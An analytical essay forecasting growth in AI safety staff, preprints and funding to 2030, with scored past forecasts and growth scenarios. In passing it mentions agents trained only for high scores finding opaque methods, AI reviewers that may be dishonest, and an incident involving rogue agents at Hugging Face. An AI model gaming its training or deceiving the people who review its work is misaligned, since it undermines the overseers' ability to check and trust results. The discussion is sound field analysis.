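If checking AI's work takes half as long as doing it, handing half of the tasks to AI multiplies output by 1.4. That equals about 16 months of hiring in a field growing by 30% a year. Raising AI's share to 90% increases the multiple only to 2.1, because people then spend most of their time checking AI's work. At that share, cutting checking time from 50% to 20% of the time needed to do the work nearly doubles output.

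So far, checking agents' solutions to well-defined problems seems fairly quick. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers train agents only to get high scores, since the agents may then find methods that work but nobody understands. One remedy they suggest is to train agents to produce work people can follow.

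AI systems can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that did the work. This is more serious in alignment research than in ordinary software, because researchers may also be trying to establish whether the reviewer itself is honest.

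The field of alignment already has too few experienced researchers to mentor newcomers, and those same researchers are also the best able to check new work. If they spend their time reviewing AI agents' results, they will have less time to train the newcomers who would become the next reviewers.

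## Making a forecast and checking earlier ones

The field will probably have about 2,000 technical full-time equivalents in 2030, under the same definition McAleese used to get 604 in 2025. A reasonable range is 1,200 to 3,300. Forecasters have predicted the numbers of staff and papers fairly well one to three years ahead, but they badly underestimated funding.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

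The table shows the scores for seven forecasts. The range in brackets runs from each forecast's 25th percentile to its 75th.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, 2025 | 484 | 604 | 1.25 |
| Preprints, December 2020 to June 2021 | 287 (239–339) | 260 | 0.91 |
| Preprints, January 2021 to January 2022 | 583 (497–689) | 560 | 0.96 |
| Preprints, February 2021 to February 2023 | 1,464 (1,184–1,763) | 1,211 | 0.83 |
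| Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants, 2021 | $50.3M | $64.1M | 1.27 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants, 2025 | $75.5M ($46M–$119M) | $157M to $351M | 2.1 to 4.6 |
| Open Philanthropy's total giving, 2025 | $587M | Over $1 billion | At least 1.7 |

The first forecast, from McAleese's 2022 model, was that technical staff would grow 28% a year to reach 484 in 2025. The growth rate was about right, but the starting point was too low. The model implied only about 231 people in 2022, although McAleese had just counted 277, because it fitted a smooth curve to more than twenty years of estimates and the curve ran below the most recent one. Applying the same growth rate to the count itself gives 277 × 1.28³ = 581, and applying it to McAleese's rounded figure of 300 gives 629. Both are within 5% of the actual 2025 figure.

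Some of that accuracy may be luck, because the two counts cover different people. A fairer test uses only the named groups and leaves out the independent researchers and students in the 2022 count. If the older groups added to the count in 2025 had no staff in 2022, growth of 28% a year predicts 413 people for 2025. If they were already at full size in 2022, it predicts 713. The actual figure of 604 lies between the two, so the data are compatible with 28% growth but can't confirm it.

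McAleese's forecast for organisations did worse. At the predicted growth of 14% a year, 20 technical organisations would have become about 30 by 2025, but the new list had 67 active ones. Much of the difference comes from a more thorough search. McAleese also expected 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 in one part of the post and by 2030 in another. Starting from 604, the field would reach 1,000 by 2028 if it grew 18% a year and by 2030 if it grew 11% a year, so it will probably pass 1,000 before both dates.

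The preprint forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, 84 forecasters predicted the number of papers that would appear on arXiv over six months. Metaculus repeated the question for periods of one and two years. All three actual counts were within the middle half of the forecast but below the median, and the two-year forecast was the furthest off.

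A longer version of the question covers 2021 to 2026 and is due to resolve on December 31, 2026. BellardiaLemonus reported a median of 6,600 in the essay on AI safety's place in AI research. According to Metaculus, the median was 7,121 when the question closed in February 2025, and the middle half ran from 4,841 to about 10,060.

The result will probably be above the median. The shorter questions imply about 560 preprints in 2021 and 650 in 2022. For the total to reach 7,121, the yearly number would have to grow by about 36% a year from 2022 to 2026. The arXiv search described earlier, which used different terms, found growth rates at least twice as high in each year from 2023 to 2025. At half those rates, and with no growth in 2026, the total would be about 8,700. At the full rates, it would have passed 10,060 before the end of 2025.

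So forecasts were slightly too high before ChatGPT changed the field and have probably been too low since. The longer forecast already looks out of date. Its median for February 2021 to February 2031 was about 14,400 when Metaculus closed the question in April 2025. Subtracting the shorter forecast's median of 7,121 leaves fewer than 1,800 preprints a year after 2026, but if the total grows steadily to 7,121, about 2,200 will appear in 2026. Together, the two medians imply that research on these topics will shrink. Different people answered the two questions, and few of them may have updated their answers.

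BellardiaLemonus also used these forecasts to predict that safety would catch up with the rest of AI, but the essay's numbers imply that it would fall behind. The essay put the ratio of AI safety results to AI results on arXiv at 1 to 754 and expected it to reach about 1 to 45 by 2031. The first ratio counts only papers containing the phrase "AI safety", while the second also counts interpretability and explainability. By the wider definition, the ratio was already about 1 to 32 (1,557 results against 50,513).

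### Why the funding forecasts failed

Forecasters underestimated Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants for 2021, and underestimated those for 2025 by much more. tetraspace (2021), in *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area*, asked about 2021, and the result was 27% above the forecast. Charles (2021), in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, asked about 2025. The median forecast was still $75.5 million when that question closed at the end of May 2025, slightly below the $78 million that BellardiaLemonus had reported three years earlier. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave two to five times the forecast, depending on whether security and field-building count as well as technical safety. Even the lower figure is above the middle half of the forecast.

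The 2030 forecast is already out of date. Its median was $142 million and its upper quartile $395 million, but Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Charles also asked about total giving, and forecasters made the same error. They expected $587 million for 2025, but Coefficient Giving's annual letter reported more than $1 billion, or roughly $800 million without outside donors' money. For 2030, they expected $929 million. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, although about half of that is a one-off increase for global health.

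The number of papers is easier to forecast than grant funding because thousands of people decide separately whether to write one, and most of their decisions change little from year to year. One couple supplies most of Coefficient's money, so a single change of strategy can double the field's funding. Finding out what the largest donors plan to do is therefore more useful for forecasting grants than fitting curves to past funding.

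### Technical staff in 2030, step by step

This forecast is for the number of FTEs at organisations that do technical AI safety work in September 2030, counted the way McAleese counted them in September 2025. It leaves out AI agents and most academics who don't use the safety label. If a later count includes a new kind of organisation, anyone scoring the forecast should first revise the 2025 figure to include it too.

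The base for the forecast is McAleese's count of 604, not the value of a fitted curve. McAleese probably missed some groups, and a reader who wants to include them can multiply every figure below by 1.25 to 1.5.

**Take a range of rates.** Each rate in the table has some evidence behind it.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | September 2027 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Groups on both of McAleese's lists | 731 | 973 |
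| 21% | McAleese's curve since 2010 | 884 | 1,567 |
| 26% | The rounded counts for 2022 and 2025 | 959 | 1,918 |
| 40% | Coefficient's likely spending, 2026 to 2028 | 1,184 | 3,248 |

The 10% case assumes that people stop founding organisations, which is unlikely while donors are looking for founders. The 40% case assumes that staff numbers grow as fast as the largest funder's spending. In the earlier model of three-year grants, spending by Coefficient's grantees roughly doubles between 2026 and 2028, or grows 41% a year. Some of the increase will pay for higher salaries and more computing power, both of which Coefficient encourages. If the cost per person rises by 15% a year, staff numbers can grow by only about 22% a year.

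A forecast needs a ceiling on the field's size. Nobody knows how large the field could become, so it is better to test several ceilings than to defend one. Suppose the field is now growing at 26% a year and follows a logistic curve. It would have about 1,550 people in 2030 with a ceiling of 3,000, and about 1,800 with a ceiling of 10,000. Over five years, the choice of ceiling matters less than the choice between annual growth rates of 21% and 40%.

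Supervision is a more immediate limit. Under the earlier assumptions about mentoring, 40% growth would take about 30 hours of each supervisor's week, so it would be hard to sustain for five years without many experienced recruits from other fields.

A forecast can be adjusted for known commitments, but even very large grants to named organisations change the total only a little. If the field grows 26% a year, it would add about 450 people between September 2026 and September 2028. Resolution, which has the largest grant, would supply at most 80 of them, and fewer after subtracting the people it hires from other safety groups. Epoch AI plans to triple its capacity, but McAleese's 2022 count listed it as non-technical.

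New organisations could move it more, since they produced most of the growth between 2022 and 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious safety projects. Coefficient thinks many of these people now work at the leading AI companies. A founder who leaves capabilities research adds one person to the field immediately and perhaps a dozen later, but one who leaves a company's safety team adds nobody at first because they were already in the field.

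The extra money is a reason to set the central growth rate slightly above 26%, and the shortage of supervisors is a reason not to go far above it. Growth of 27% a year gives about 2,000 people. The range can be based on the error in McAleese's model, which was off by a factor of 1.25 over three years. An error that compounded at the same pace would reach a factor of 1.45 over five years, giving a range of about 1,300 to 2,800 people if the central growth rate were 26%. A single past error is a weak guide to future ones, so a range of 1,200 to 3,300 is safer, with perhaps one chance in five that the result still falls outside it.

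Repeating McAleese's count in September 2027 would be the best test of whether the forecast should change. Fewer than 800 people would point to about 1,200 in 2030 if the slower growth continued, while more than 1,150 would make 3,000 plausible. A count between 880 and 960 could not distinguish the 21% case from the 26% case, because a few missed organisations could account for the difference.

The same steps give about 1,500 to 1,900 non-technical FTEs in 2030, from a base of 500 and annual growth of 25% to 30%. That forecast is weaker because the base includes organisations that work on AI safety only part of the time.

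### How high the safety share can go

The share of papers on safety at the three leading machine-learning conferences grew by 58% a year from 2019 to 2026. At that rate it would rise from 8.3% to about 52% in 2030 and pass 100% in under six years.

The logistic curve introduced earlier avoids this because it levels off at a ceiling, K. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(s / (K − s)) = r × (t − t₀)

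Here s is the safety share in year t, t₀ is the year in which it reaches half the ceiling, and r sets how steep the curve is. For any chosen ceiling, fitting a line to the yearly values of the left-hand side gives r and t₀. The eight years of data give r = 0.57 and a halfway point in 2026 with a ceiling of 15%, and r = 0.51 and a halfway point in 2028 with a ceiling of 30%.

| Year | Ceiling of 15% | Ceiling of 30% | 58% a year, no ceiling |
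|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (actual share 8.3%) | 7.6% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 2027 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| 2028 | 11.4% | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| 2030 | 13.6% | 22.0% | 52.5% |

We can't tell from the data which ceiling is right, so we have to choose it on other grounds. Both lines explain about 95% of the variation in the transformed shares, and both run a little below the actual figure for 2026.

Generative AI made up about half of the papers at leading conferences in 2025. If it stays at half and nearly all safety papers belong to it, safety could reach 30% of all papers only if three in five generative AI papers were about safety. That seems too high for a subject that most researchers take up for one project. A 15% share would require three in ten, which is still a lot. Ethics research, an older subject with a similar audience, has stayed between 5% and 7% of papers since 2020. A safety share of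 about 14% in 2030 is therefore more plausible than 22%, and it would not be surprising if the share leveled off at 10%.

Even so, the number of safety papers could keep growing quickly. If the three conferences accepted 29% more papers each year, as they did from 2019 to 2025, they would accept almost 44,000 in 2030. If 13.6% of those were about safety, there would be about 6,000 safety papers, up from 744 in 2025, which is growth of 52% a year. However, the conferences might not find enough reviewers to accept that many papers.

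### Events that would break the trend

All these projections assume that the next few years will resemble the last few. Five kinds of event could make the projections wrong, and not all of these events would shrink the field.

#### A fall in funding

Much of the money that donors expect to give depends on the price of AI shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

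Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff could fund about $37 billion a year in new donations. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion a year, about as much as Manifund expected from all the funders on its list in 2026. But the estimate depends on donors giving away 10% of their assets each year, and many of them care more about global health or animal welfare. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through his organisation.

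TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out the danger in this arrangement. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, depends on philanthropic grants. If AI shares fell after a serious accident, the budget for such investigations could shrink just when they were most needed. The argument applies better to future donors than to present ones, because most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune. That fortune is also partly exposed to such a fall, since Meta, Facebook's parent, is spending heavily on AI.

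A fall in funding would take time to reduce headcount. Suppose Coefficient's new AI commitments dropped from $1 billion in 2026 to $500 million a year afterwards. With three-year grants, its grantees' spending would still rise from about $506 million in 2026 to $667 million in 2028, and would drop to $500 million only in 2029. If technical staff grew by 26% a year until September 2028 and then stopped growing, there would be about 1,200 in 2030, the bottom of the range above. The effect would come much sooner if donors cancelled grants they had already promised, as happened after FTX went bankrupt.

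#### A major accident

An accident that killed people or shut down essential services would probably make more people want to work on safety. The Hugging Face break-in did far less harm and still seems to have brought in applicants. Governments might create jobs quickly, although Berger says their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

Suppose an accident in late 2027 raised growth from 26% to 60% for two years, and growth then fell to 10% as attention faded. The field would have about 2,700 technical staff in 2030 instead of 1,900. The extra people would be inexperienced, and many might leave when funding fell, as the history of prion research suggests. An accident could also lead donors and governments to favor restricting AI over research on aligning it, and more of the growth would then be in policy work.

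#### Heavy automation

If AI agents do most of the work, headcount will no longer be a good measure of how much research gets done. If funders pay for agents instead of staff, headcount could grow slowly while the field produces far more. Suppose AI multiplied output by 2.1, as in one case of the earlier model of review time. A field that grew 21% a year to 1,567 people by 2030 would then produce slightly more than a field that grew 40% a year to 3,248 people without AI. Automation could therefore affect output by 2030 as much as the difference between those growth rates.

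Metaculus forecasters gave a 63% chance that NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR will publish an AI-authored paper before 2028. Once such papers are common, a rising paper count may reflect easier writing more than new knowledge. A forecast made now should therefore also track how much computing power alignment groups buy and how many of their results other researchers use.

#### A pause in developing more capable AI

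A pause would leave many skilled people with less to do. OpenAI probably has between 1,125 and 2,250 research staff. If a tenth of them moved to alignment during a long pause, they would add 110 to 225 people, or 19% to 37% of McAleese's 2025 count, and they would already know how to run large experiments. OpenAI used part of its two-week pause in 2026 to strengthen alignment training, which shows that a company can shift effort to alignment.

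A long pause might reduce donations, because it would lower AI companies' expected profits and so the value of donors' shares. Some donors would also feel less urgency. On balance, a pause of a few months would probably change the 2030 total very little, while a pause of several years would make company staff the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that AI labs will collaborate "at least a little" on safety in 2030. The forecasters must have had a strict definition of collaboration in mind, since OpenAI and Anthropic already help pay for the same alignment research fund.

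#### Absorption into ordinary machine learning

Alignment research could also succeed so well that people stop calling it alignment, as has partly happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the conference tracker's makers reclassified all alignment training as ordinary machine learning, the safety share for 2026 would fall from 8.3% to about 6.7%, even though researchers were still doing the same work. This estimate assumes that alignment training papers are as common in 2026 as in the whole dataset.

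Company headcounts would be affected too, as OpenAI's reorganisation has already shown. A forecaster can guard against this by keeping a fixed sample of older papers and job descriptions and having each new classifier or counter re-sort it. If fewer of the papers are now classed as safety, the definition has narrowed, and the forecaster can correct for that before concluding that the field has shrunk.
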